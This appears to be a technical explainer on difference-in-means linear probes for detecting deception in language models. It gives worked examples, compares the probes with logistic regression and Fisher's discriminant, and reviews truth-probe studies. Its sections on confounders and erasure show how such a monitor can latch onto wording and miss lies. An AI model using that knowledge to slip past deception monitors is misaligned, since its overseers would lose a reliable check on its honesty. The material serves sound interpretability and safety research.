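# Difference-in-means linear probes for deception: how the direction is derived, and what it does and does not establish

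## How a difference-in-means probe is built

A difference-in-means probe scores a language model's internal state, rather than the text it writes, for a property such as deception. To build one, researchers run the model on deceptive and honest examples, record its internal state on each, average the states for each set, and subtract the honest average from the deceptive one. The result is a single direction. The probe scores a new response by how far the model's internal state lies along that direction, and flags the response as deceptive if the score is high enough.

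People want such a detector because a good lie and an honest answer can read the same even when the computation behind them differs. The method also needs about as little computation as a detector can. Papers variously call it difference of means, mass-mean, or mean shift. Many published deception probes use a closely related method that gets its direction from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier. The two directions can differ greatly even on the same data, so a result about one does not automatically hold for the other.

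### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through layers that revise it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, so a ten-word reply produces hundreds of activations.

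In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads the token's vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it. Some of what the layers add comes from earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention. An activation recorded in the middle of a reply can therefore contain information about an instruction that came long before it, and much of the work on deception depends on this.

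Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate to represent lying, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the coordinates. The dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, measures how far an activation lies along a direction. A linear probe is a classifier that computes only this dot product, with one fixed direction.

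Linear probes in this sense go back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which attached them to every layer of image-recognition networks. Alain and Bengio trained the probes separately from the network so that the probes could not change the activations they measured. A probe that works shows that the information is present at that layer in a form a weighted sum can pick out, but not that the model uses it. The usual test of whether the model uses it is steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model generates and watching whether its behaviour changes.

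### The recipe

Building a difference-in-means probe starts with labelled data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), for example, uses 306 true facts and a training design borrowed from the evaluation group Apollo Research. Each fact is used in a contrast pair, which is two inputs built to differ only in the property of interest. In one input, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) describes the assistant as honest, and in the other it describes the assistant as deceptive. In both, the user asks for a fact and the assistant begins to state it, but the text stops five words short of the end, where the sentence could still turn out true or false.

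The assistant's words are identical in the two copies, and the "deceptive" label here comes entirely from the instruction. Other datasets label the answer instead, so the honest and deceptive members of a pair reply to the same question with different words. Papers call the direction derived from either kind of data a deception direction.

The next step is to choose which tokens to use. Bajwa and Poesio use only the assistant's unfinished sentence, which is 7 of the 56 tokens in the pair they print. They exclude the system prompt because it contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", and a probe built from those tokens could separate the classes by vocabulary alone. Formatting markers can also weaken the probe. In another of their datasets, on high-stakes situations, these markers made up 53% of the tokens and were the same in both classes, so they diluted any difference between the classes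 until the researchers removed them.

The next step is to choose a layer. Bajwa and Poesio tried all 32, each time building the direction on four fifths of the training data and testing it on the remaining fifth, in rotation. They scored each layer by AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance (the worked example below shows how to compute it). Every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, and layers 12 and 13 scored exactly 1, so they chose layer 12. With ten layers so close to perfect, the training data provides almost no basis for predicting which would work best on a different kind of lie. The layer can also be fixed in advance. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) chose a layer a little under halfway through each of three models before running anything. In a later sweep over ten depths, that layer's AUROC was within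 0.004 of the best layer's in each model, averaged over three concepts, none of which was deception.

A reply has many tokens and the alarm needs one number, so there has to be a rule for pooling. The simplest rule takes the last token only. Another averages over all the chosen tokens, and a third, attention pooling, trains a small extra component to decide how much weight each token gets. For a difference-in-means probe, averaging has a convenient property: the average of the token scores equals the score of the average activation, because a dot product is itself a sum. (Taking the maximum score does not work this way, and one odd token can then set off the alarm.)

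The best rule seems to depend on where the evidence sits in the text. On held-out pairs from their deception data, Bajwa and Poesio's difference-in-means probe scored 0.948 with the last token and 1.000 with the average over tokens. On sycophancy, where the assistant agrees with a user's false claim, the last token did best, at 0.976. The sycophantic and candid replies followed one template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging mixed the informative token with a dozen uninformative ones.

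The rest is arithmetic. Average the pooled activations of the deceptive examples, average those of the honest examples, and subtract:

$$d = \mu_{\text{deceptive}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}$$

The score of a new activation $x$ is its dot product with this direction:

$$\text{score}(x) = d \cdot x$$

Computing the direction requires no optimisation. The only settings are the choices already made about data, tokens, layer and pooling, which is one reason to give those choices so much attention.

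Many implementations also centre the data, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) always do in *The Geometry of Truth*. Centring means subtracting the average of the whole dataset from every activation. This leaves $d$ unchanged, because both class means move by the same amount, and it shifts every score by the same constant, so the examples keep their ranking. If the two classes are equally large, a score of zero now falls exactly halfway between the class means, and the probe can flag any positive score without a separate offset. Centring a new dataset on its own average has the same effect, but it requires a batch of responses with a similar mix of honest and deceptive ones. A monitor scoring a single response has to subtract the training average instead.

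### Six activations worked through

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show every step. Suppose three honest examples have activations (1,0), (3,0) and (5,3), and three deceptive examples have activations (6,3), (5,5) and (4,1).

The honest mean is ((1+3+5)/3, (0+0+3)/3) = (3,1), and the deceptive mean is ((6+5+4)/3, (3+5+1)/3) = (5,3). Subtracting the honest mean from the deceptive mean gives the direction (2,2). Each activation's score is its dot product with this direction, so (5,3) scores 2×5 + 2×3 = 16. The average of all six points is (4,2), which scores 12, so each score in the centred column is 12 lower.

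| Class | Activation | Score | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1,0) | 2 | −10 |
| Honest | (3,0) | 6 | −6 |
| Honest | (5,3) | 16 | 4 |
| Deceptive | (6,3) | 18 | 6 |
| Deceptive | (5,5) | 20 | 8 |
| Deceptive | (4,1) | 10 | −2 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores above a randomly chosen honest one. Three examples of each kind make nine pairs. The deceptive scores 18 and 20 are higher than all three honest scores, which accounts for six pairs. The deceptive score 10 is higher than 2 and 6 but lower than 16. The deceptive example therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value below 0.5 would mean that honest examples tend to score higher.

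AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots recall (the share of deceptive responses that the probe flags) against the false-positive rate (the share of honest responses that it flags) as the threshold falls. AUROC therefore summarizes performance across all thresholds, but using the probe as an actual alarm requires choosing one.

The class means score 8 and 16, so a natural threshold is the halfway point, 12. Scores above 12 belong to activations that lie closer to the deceptive mean than to the honest one. This threshold catches two of the three lies and misses the one at 10, for a recall of 2/3. It also wrongly flags the honest example at 16, for a false-positive rate of 1/3. People monitoring large amounts of mostly honest text would usually set the threshold higher, accepting lower recall to reduce the false-positive rate.

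No linear probe can achieve an AUROC above 8/9 on these six points, however it is fitted. The third honest activation, (5,3), sits exactly on the deceptive mean, so along any direction its score equals the average of the three deceptive scores, and at least one deceptive example must score below it. A low AUROC can come from a badly chosen direction or from classes that no flat boundary separates, and the AUROC alone is not enough to determine which.

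### Logistic regression and the tilted boundary

Logistic regression also ends with a direction and a dot product, but it gets there by optimisation. It starts from a formula for the probability that an activation is deceptive,

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An optimiser adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until these probabilities match the training labels as well as they can. The points where $p$ is one half form a flat boundary between the classes, and $w$, which serves as the probe's direction, is perpendicular to it.

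A difference in means counts all examples in a class equally. In logistic regression, examples close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it have a lot of influence, while those far out on the correct side have almost none. With thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples, a flat boundary can almost certainly separate the training classes completely. The fit then moves towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and its weights keep growing unless researchers add a penalty on their size.

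Marks and Tegmark describe how this procedure can miss a feature's actual direction, even on clean data, if a second feature varies independently of the first and its direction is not at right angles to the first. In a made-up example, suppose lying moves an activation along the first coordinate only, to +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer. Suppose also that formality of tone adds the same amount to both coordinates, anywhere from −5 to 5, and is equally common in lies and honest answers. The class means are then (1,0) and (−1,0), and their difference, (2,0), points exactly along the lying coordinate.

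This direction is a poor detector. A formal honest answer with formality 3 has the activation (2,3) and scores 4, while a casual lie with formality −3 has the activation (−2,−3) and scores −4, so the honest answer looks far more deceptive than the lie. The direction (1,−1) cancels the formality, so every honest answer scores −1 and every lie scores 1. Logistic regression will find this second direction, which is 45 degrees away from the feature and puts half its weight on a coordinate that lying does not affect, purely to subtract noise.

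(1,−1) is the better probe for sorting more data of the same kind, while (2,0) is better for finding where the model represents lying or for pushing the model towards or away from it. The case for (2,0) depends on formality being equally common in both classes. If the lies in the dataset had been more formal, the difference of means would have included some formality as well.

In real models the tilt can be very large. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared fitted weights with the difference of means for 150 probes across two models of seven to eight billion parameters. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The comparison relied on each probe's "activation pattern", a vector computed from the fitted weights that describes how the data varies with the probe's score.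 The pattern matched the difference of means almost perfectly, with a median cosine of 0.99. The fitted weights had a median cosine with the pattern of only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, which correspond to angles of more than 70 degrees. The fitted weights were also less stable. Among five refits on overlapping data, the least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means. These probes predicted success on tasks, so the figures indicate how large the tilt can get but do not measure it for deception.

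Any useful linear probe must still lie within 90 degrees of $d$. The research group EleutherAI proved that a linear predictor that does better than a constant guess must have a positive dot product with the difference of means. If the dot product were zero or negative, the deceptive examples would on average score no higher than the honest ones, and under the usual measures of error, giving every example the same score would do at least as well. The 90-degree limit rules out half of the space but still allows angles like the ones above.

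### Correcting for covariance

The noise-cancelling that logistic regression does by optimisation also has a closed formula. Take every activation, subtract the mean of its own class, and compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of what remains. This within-class covariance records how widely the activations spread in each direction for reasons that have nothing to do with the label. Multiplying the difference of means by its inverse gives Fisher's linear discriminant, which the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1936:

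$$w = \Sigma^{-1} d$$

The inverse shrinks $d$ along directions where the spread is wide. In the formality case, nearly all the spread lies along the diagonal (1,1). The difference of means, (2,0), is the sum of (1,1) and (1,−1). The correction shrinks the (1,1) part to almost nothing, leaving the direction (1,−1).

The six-point example shows a milder version. Its within-class covariance matrix has rows (5/3, 4/3) and (4/3, 7/3), and multiplying (2,2) by the inverse gives a vector along (3,1), about 27 degrees from the original. The honest scores become 3, 9 and 18, and the deceptive ones 21, 20 and 13. The squared gap between the class averages, divided by the variance of scores within the classes, rises from 2.40 to 2.53, the highest ratio any direction can reach. But the AUROC is still 8/9, and the halfway threshold, now 14, still misclassifies the same two points.

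Fisher's direction and the plain difference coincide exactly when $d$ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, meaning that the matrix scales $d$ without changing its direction (*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026). The simplest such case is equal variance in all directions, but activations are far from this. In the data behind *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), activations with 8,192 coordinates varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions.

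Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and classes that are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression finds Fisher's direction up to scale. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that, in practice, replacing one with the other on balanced and well-separated classes hardly changed its main result.

The correction needs a good estimate of $\Sigma$, which is hard to get. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, while 306 contrast pairs supply only 612 activations. With fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated matrix has no inverse. With somewhat more examples than coordinates, it has one, but errors in the estimate carry over into the probe, as *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) warns. The usual remedy is to add a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal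 of the matrix before inverting it. Sadeghi and Becker use this to treat the directions as a single family. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction close to the one from a full covariance correction, and as $\lambda$ grows, the direction moves towards the plain difference of means.

The penalty in logistic regression acts in much the same way. According to *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a heavily penalised logistic regression approaches the difference of means on balanced, centred data. A deception result from a logistic-regression probe is therefore better evidence about difference-in-means probes if the penalty was strong. However, many pipelines, including Bajwa and Poesio's, first rescale each coordinate to have the same variance. The heavily penalised limit is then a difference of means with each coordinate divided by its original variance, which already includes part of the covariance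 correction.

Leaving out the covariance correction makes the probe somewhat less accurate on data like the training data. For detecting hallucinations, meaning confident false output that need not be intentional, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.834 for the plain difference in means and 0.920 for a version of Fisher's discriminant with a stabilised covariance estimate. When the difference-in-means direction was removed from the activations and a new probe was fitted to what was left, the AUROC fell to 0.499, which is chance. Theory predicts this result, because no linear predictor can beat a constant guess once the class means are equal.

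The correction may hurt a probe used outside the dataset it was computed from, since it encodes that dataset's nuisance variation. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* moved probes from one language model to another and varied the strength of the correction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, removing the last of the correction lowered AUROC in the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 and raised it in the second model from 0.81 to 0.82. The loss was much larger than the gain, but on all four of the study's core tasks the plain difference of means kept the largest share of its original performance after transfer. Marks and Tegmark apply the inverse covariance when the test data comes from the same source as the training data, and use the plain difference of means otherwise.

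### Origins in steering

Researchers in this area first used the difference of means to change a model's answers, and only later to grade them. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B answer TruthfulQA questions more truthfully. They selected a few dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and shifted each head's output along a "truthful" direction at every step of generation. For the direction, they tried both the weights of a fitted linear probe and the vector from the mean activation for false answers to the mean activation for true ones, which they called the mass mean shift.

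The unmodified model scored 30.5% on a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness. The probe weights raised the score to 34.8%, and the mass mean shift raised it to 42.3%. Li and colleagues concluded that the direction most correlated with truth need not be the one that causes truthful text. The comparison was not quite even, because they used each direction at its own best strength, and the mass mean shift disturbed the model's ordinary predictions several times as much as the probe weights did.

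Sadeghi and Becker's experiments avoid this problem by holding the side effect on unrelated text fixed. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the direction that steered best was at least as close to the plain difference of means as the direction that detected best. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the plain difference, though this advantage shrank or vanished when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

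Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark used the steering vector as a classifier in experiments on simple true and false statements, and called the method mass-mean probing. The same formula can be used for deception by changing only the labels on the examples. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), for instance, defines its mass-mean probe as the mean of the deceptive activations minus the mean of the honest ones, with a threshold on the dot product between this direction and an activation.

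## What the subtraction cancels and what it leaves in

A difference-in-means direction reflects only how the two sets of examples differ on average. Deceptive and honest replies usually differ in more than deception. For example, the lies might be longer or more defensive, or contain more denials. Under one assumption about activations, we can calculate exactly how much each difference contributes to the probe.

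### Activations as sums of features

The assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the popularity of the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature here can be any property of the input, such as its language, its topic or the presence of a denial. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes the hypothesis as a sum, which for an activation $x$ is

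$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

Each $a_i$ is a fixed direction for one feature, and $z_i$ is the strength of that feature in this input. Most strengths are zero for any given input.

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the difference of means splits up feature by feature:

$$d = \sum_i \left( \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{deceptive}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{honest}} \right) a_i$$

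Each feature's direction enters $d$ multiplied by the difference in that feature's average strength between the two classes. If every example is in English, the English feature cancels, however much it contributes to each activation. Any feature that is stronger on average in the lies, whether it is deception or something else, contributes to $d$ in proportion to that difference and to the length of its direction.

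The subtraction compares only the class averages. If half the lies were very formal and half very casual, while the honest replies were all neutral, formality would cancel out of $d$ even though it separated the classes perfectly.

### A worked example with denials

Suppose deception moves an activation 1 unit along the first coordinate, and a denial ("I never opened that file") moves it 5 units along the second. A reply with neither is at the origin. Half the replies are deceptive, and denials appear in 80% of the deceptive replies and 20% of the honest ones.

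The deceptive mean is (1, 0.8×5) = (1,4) and the honest mean is (0, 0.2×5) = (0,1). Subtracting them gives the direction (1,3), whose wording component is three times its deception component. Its cosine similarity with the deception direction, (1,0), is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, so the two are about 72 degrees apart.

| Reply | Share of its class | Activation | Score with (1,3) | Score with (1,0) |
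|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no denial | 80% | (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, denial | 20% | (0,5) | 15 | 0 |
| Lie, no denial | 20% | (1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| Lie, denial | 80% | (1,5) | 16 | 1 |

An honest denial scores 15 and a lie without a denial scores 1. The class means score 13 and 3, so the threshold halfway between them is 8. An alarm set at 8 flags exactly the replies that contain a denial.

The AUROC still looks excellent, at 0.96. The probe ranks a lie below an honest reply only when the honest reply contains a denial and the lie doesn't, which happens in 0.2×0.2 = 4% of pairs. Held-out data from the same source would give the same AUROC. If half the replies in each class contained a denial, the AUROC would be 0.75, but the alarm would flag half of the lies and half of the honest replies, which is no better than chance. If denials instead appeared in 20% of lies and 80% of honest replies,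 the AUROC would be 0.36.

Matching the wording removes the error. If 80% of the honest replies also contain a denial, the means are (1,4) and (0,4), and the direction is (1,0). Every lie then scores 1 and every honest reply scores 0. The denials can stay in the data as long as they are equally common in both classes. Another way to balance them is to add a second batch of data in which the association is reversed. Marks and Tegmark do something like this when they add negated statements to their training data.

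The denial rates of the two classes have to match closely. If the gap between them is $g$, the direction is $(1, 5g)$, and an honest denial scores $25g$. A lie without a denial scores 1, so the honest denial scores higher whenever the gap is more than 4 percentage points. At 5 points, the direction's cosine with the deception direction is 0.97, but the probe still ranks the honest denial above the lie. Chance alone can produce gaps like this. With a true denial rate of one half and 50 unpaired examples per class, the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points, and with 306 per class it is still 4. Contrast pairs with identical wording avoid the problem because they make the gap zero.

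Researchers can only match features they have thought of, and they need to match average strength as well as frequency, because the denials in lies might be more emphatic. They cannot match a feature that accompanies every lie and no honest reply, such as an instruction to lie that appears in the prompts for only one class. If denials were such a feature, the direction would be (1,5), and no method could separate deception from denial using those examples alone.

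Even when the subtraction cancels wording completely, the resulting direction can still respond to wording if the feature directions for deception and wording are not perpendicular. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls such features entangled and gives the example of gender and profession in word embeddings, where changing one also changes the other. Lying and formality were entangled in this way in the earlier example.

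### Whether a fitted probe avoids the problem

On the four activations in the table, logistic regression would find (1,0), because that direction leaves the widest gap between the classes. This result depends on the deception coordinate having no noise. If both coordinates instead carry random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the variance within each class is 1 along the deception coordinate and 5 along the wording coordinate (4 from the denials and 1 from the noise). Fisher's correction divides by these variances, which turns (1,3) into (1,0.6). The corrected direction is much closer to (1,0), with a cosine of 0.86, but an honest denial still scores 3 on average, while a lie without a denial scores 1.

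The correction leaves some wording in because, in these data, a denial is evidence of a lie, and a classifier that ignored it would make more mistakes on the training distribution. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues more generally that it is hard to train a classifier that uses no spuriously correlated feature. So if a logistic-regression probe relies on wording, a difference-in-means probe plausibly does too, but the degree of reliance can be very different.

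### Contamination without the feature picture

Activations may not really be tidy sums of features. The central conclusion holds anyway, because an exact identity splits the difference of means for any labelled confounder. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, derive it for covariances in a study of image embeddings. For denials, dividing their identity by the variance of the deception label gives

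$$d = d_{\text{within}} + g\,(\mu_{\text{denial}} - \mu_{\text{no denial}})$$

The first term is a weighted sum of two differences between lies and honest replies, one among replies that contain a denial and one among replies that do not. The second term is the gap in denial rates between lies and honest replies, times the average difference between replies with and without a denial.

In the worked example, the first term is 0.64×(1,0), or (0.64,0). Replies with denials differ from the others by (0.6,5), where the first coordinate is nonzero because replies with denials are also more often lies. Multiplying this difference by the gap of 0.6 gives the second term, (0.36,3). The two terms add up to (1,3), as before. Researchers who have labels for a suspected confounder can compute both terms from real activations without knowing any feature directions.

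Contamination can be just as severe in a real model. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, built training sets for ten concepts and skewed one version so that about 90% of its examples came from a single topic. Their direction was the mean for the target concept minus the average of all the class means. On the skewed data, its cosine with the topic direction was 0.849. Removing the topic component raised the steering score from 0.306 to 0.583, slightly above the 0.565 that the same method achieved on balanced data. The skew was deliberate and extreme, so 0.849 is not a typical value.

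Researchers who decompose a direction directly also find mixtures. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between activations from unsafe and safe replies. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each vector from a few learned directions. The researchers found components related to refusing requests inside the "unsafe" direction.

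In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested a signal-to-noise ratio as a possible diagnostic for the quality of $d$. The ratio is the squared length of $d$ divided by the total variance within the two classes. On synthetic activations with a known true direction, its rank correlation with the cosine between $d$ and the true direction was 0.91. But all other features had the same distribution in both classes, so $d$ could be wrong only through sampling error. The test therefore doesn't show whether the ratio can detect a direction contaminated by other features that differ between the classes.

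A confounder has the opposite effect and raises this ratio. In the denial example, the ratio is 1/8 = 0.125 for the matched data and 10/8 = 1.25 for the confounded data, yet the direction from the confounded data has a cosine of only 0.32 with deception. So choosing the layer or dataset with the cleanest separation may well favor a contaminated direction.

### Belrose's three theorems

Nora Belrose proved three mathematical results that single out the difference of means in a post for EleutherAI. They concern linear predictors of the form $\beta \cdot x + \alpha$ with two classes, and they assume that the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, is convex and monotonic. Monotonic means that raising the output never increases the loss on a deceptive example and never reduces it on an honest one. Logistic regression's loss satisfies both conditions. Belrose calls a predictor admissible if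 its average loss is strictly lower than that of the best constant guess.

The first theorem is the 90-degree limit from the previous section, that every admissible predictor has $\beta \cdot d > 0$. It remains to prove that a constant guess does at least as well as any predictor whose average output is no higher for lies than for honest replies. Replacing each output with its class average cannot increase the average loss, because the loss is convex (Jensen's inequality). Moving both class averages to the overall average then cannot lower the output for lies or raise the output for honest replies, so again the loss cannot increase. The result is a constant guess that does at least as well as the original predictor, so the original was not admissible.

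The second theorem is the converse. Any $\beta$ with $\beta \cdot d > 0$ becomes admissible after multiplication by a suitable positive constant and a suitable choice of offset. The proof starts from the best constant guess and adds a small multiple of $\beta \cdot x$. The rate at which the loss changes is proportional to $-\beta \cdot d$, which is negative, so a small enough multiple beats the constant. (This step uses derivatives, so the loss needs to be smooth at that point.)

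The third theorem assumes that the model computes a concept from its activations with an unknown linear predictor that is admissible for the researchers' labels. Someone wants to add a vector $u$ of length 1 to the activation and be sure that the predictor's output moves in the intended direction. Adding $u$ changes the output by $\beta \cdot u$. The theorem states that the $u$ with the best worst case over all admissible predictors is $d$ scaled to length 1.

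The proof splits $\beta$ into a part along $d$ and a part perpendicular to it. The first theorem shows that the part along $d$ is positive, but the perpendicular part could point anywhere. If $u$ has any perpendicular component, some admissible reading moves the wrong way, so only a vector along $d$ moves them all the right way. This guarantees the sign of the change but not its size, because an admissible $\beta$ can have an arbitrarily small component along $d$.

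These theorems give only limited support for a deception probe, because they don't establish which direction the model uses. In the denial example, where $d$ is (1,3), the pure deception direction (1,0) and the pure wording direction (0,1) both have a positive inner product with $d$. So does (−1,1), on which deception moves the score toward honesty. All three can beat a constant guess. Belrose designed the setting for labels that may be wrong, where the model may rely on a concept that is only correlated with the one the researchers had in mind.

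The cosine with the true direction also has no positive lower bound, because making the denial direction longer pushes the cosine towards zero without violating any assumption.

The theorems also apply only to the distribution that produced $d$. If the denial rates are reversed, the difference of means becomes (1,−3), and its inner product with the old probe is 1 − 9 = −8. By the first theorem, no positive rescaling of the old probe can do better than a constant guess in that case. EleutherAI's post mentions evidence that difference-in-means directions still work well when the data changes, but leaves the explanation to future work.

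### Erasing a concept

In related work on removing concepts from activations, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the class means are equal. An earlier method, Mean Projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), equalises the means by deleting each activation's component along $d$. LEACE also equalises them, but uses the covariance of the data to change the activations as little as possible. EleutherAI showed that if the labels are available and the classes are equally large, adding half of $d$ to every honest activation and subtracting half of $d$ from every deceptive one equalises the means with an even smaller edit.

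Erasing $d$ can nevertheless leave deception easy to detect. In the denial example, deleting the component along (1,3) leaves one coordinate, proportional to the score with (3,−1). On that score, lies get 3 without a denial and −2 with one, and honest replies get 0 and −5. Both classes average −1, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess on the full data. But among replies with denials, every lie scores 3 points above every honest reply, and the same is true among replies without them.

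He and colleagues found the same pattern in medical images. They used LEACE to erase the presence of a chest tube from embeddings of chest X-rays. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After the erasure, the tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis. So when a new probe falls to chance after researchers remove a deception direction, a linear probe may still be able to detect deception within groups of similarly worded replies.

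## True and false statements in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark introduced the difference of means as a detector for telling true statements from false ones, an easier problem than detecting deception. Their study, which appeared in 2023 and was published in 2024, used Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Earlier truth probes had failed on sentences containing the word "not", which suggested that they had learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data. Marks and Tegmark therefore devoted much of the study to trying to rule out other explanations for a probe's success.

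### The datasets

The study uses statements built from templates about cities, Spanish words and numbers, and each template has an opposite version. It also uses about 37,600 varied statements from earlier work as test data.

| Dataset | Example | Statements | Correlation of truth with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Denver is in Vietnam. | 1,496 | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in Japan. | 1,496 | −0.63 |
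| Translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | 354 | 0.95 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | 354 | −0.89 |
| Number comparisons | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | 1,980 with "larger", 1,980 with "smaller" | – |

The researchers matched the true and false classes closely. For each city they wrote one true statement and one false one, and they drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones. "China" therefore ends about as many false statements as true ones, so its contribution cancels when one class mean is subtracted from the other. They also joined pairs of city statements with "and", making each half independently true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$ so that the whole statement is true half the time.

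The templates do not match true and false statements on how probable their text is. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text. True statements about cities tend to be more probable, so a direction built from them could simply measure plausibility. The correlation reverses for negated statements, because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

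### Choosing the token

To find out which activations to use, Marks and Tegmark ran a patching experiment, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Their prompt contained two city statements labelled TRUE and FALSE, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada" with its label missing. They first ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and saved every activation. Then they ran the Chicago version many times, each time replacing the activation at one token and one layer with the one from the Toronto run, and recorded how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

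In LLaMA-2-13B, replacements had a large effect in three places. One was the city's name, where a replacement probably just turns Chicago into Toronto. Another was the end of the prompt, where the activations already encode the word that the model is about to write. The third was the end of the statement, on its last word and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the model stores whether the whole statement is true there. For this model, they built their probes from the layer 15 activation at the full stop.

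Taking activations at the last word instead of the full stop sometimes gave worse data, because the largest differences between activations could reflect the word itself. For example, all the statements ending in "China" could form one cluster, whether they were true or false. In LLaMA-2-70B, however, activations at the full stop summarised statements about cities but not translations.

### Transfer to other topics

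For the probes, the researchers gave the model each statement on its own, without the labelled examples. They trained each probe on one or two datasets and tested it on all the others. They compared the difference of means with logistic regression and with contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels and looks for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation.

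In the two larger models, all three kinds of probe scored above 95% on the Spanish translations after training only on number comparisons, some using "larger" and others "smaller". The two topics share almost no words, so a probe that had learned only vocabulary could not have done this. The difference of means was about as accurate as the other methods in these models but less accurate in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the activations for number comparisons grouped by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty".

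Marks and Tegmark also tested whether plausibility could explain the results. They had an earlier model, LLaMA-13B, generate 10,000 passages of ordinary text, ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, and trained probes to tell these endings apart. The probes did well on translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where truth and probability are negatively correlated. A direction that measures only probability therefore can't explain success on both a dataset and its negation. The control doesn't show how much a truth direction also reflects probability, and there is no reason to expect a direction trained on cities alone to reflect none.

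### Steering the model's answers

The researchers next tested whether the directions affect what the model writes. They gave it two labelled translations and a third to label, and shifted the activations at the end of the third statement along a probe's direction. To measure the result, let $D$ be the probability of the answer TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over many statements. For turning false statements into true ones, the normalised indirect effect (NIE) is

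$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

Suppose $D$ averages 0.8 on true statements and −0.6 on false ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.1. The NIE is then 0.7/1.4 = 0.5, so the shift has closed half of the gap. An NIE of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. For the opposite shift, which is meant to make the model label true statements FALSE, the formula swaps the two classes.

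In the results below, each cell gives the NIE for false to true, followed by the NIE for true to false.

| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
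| "Larger" only | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
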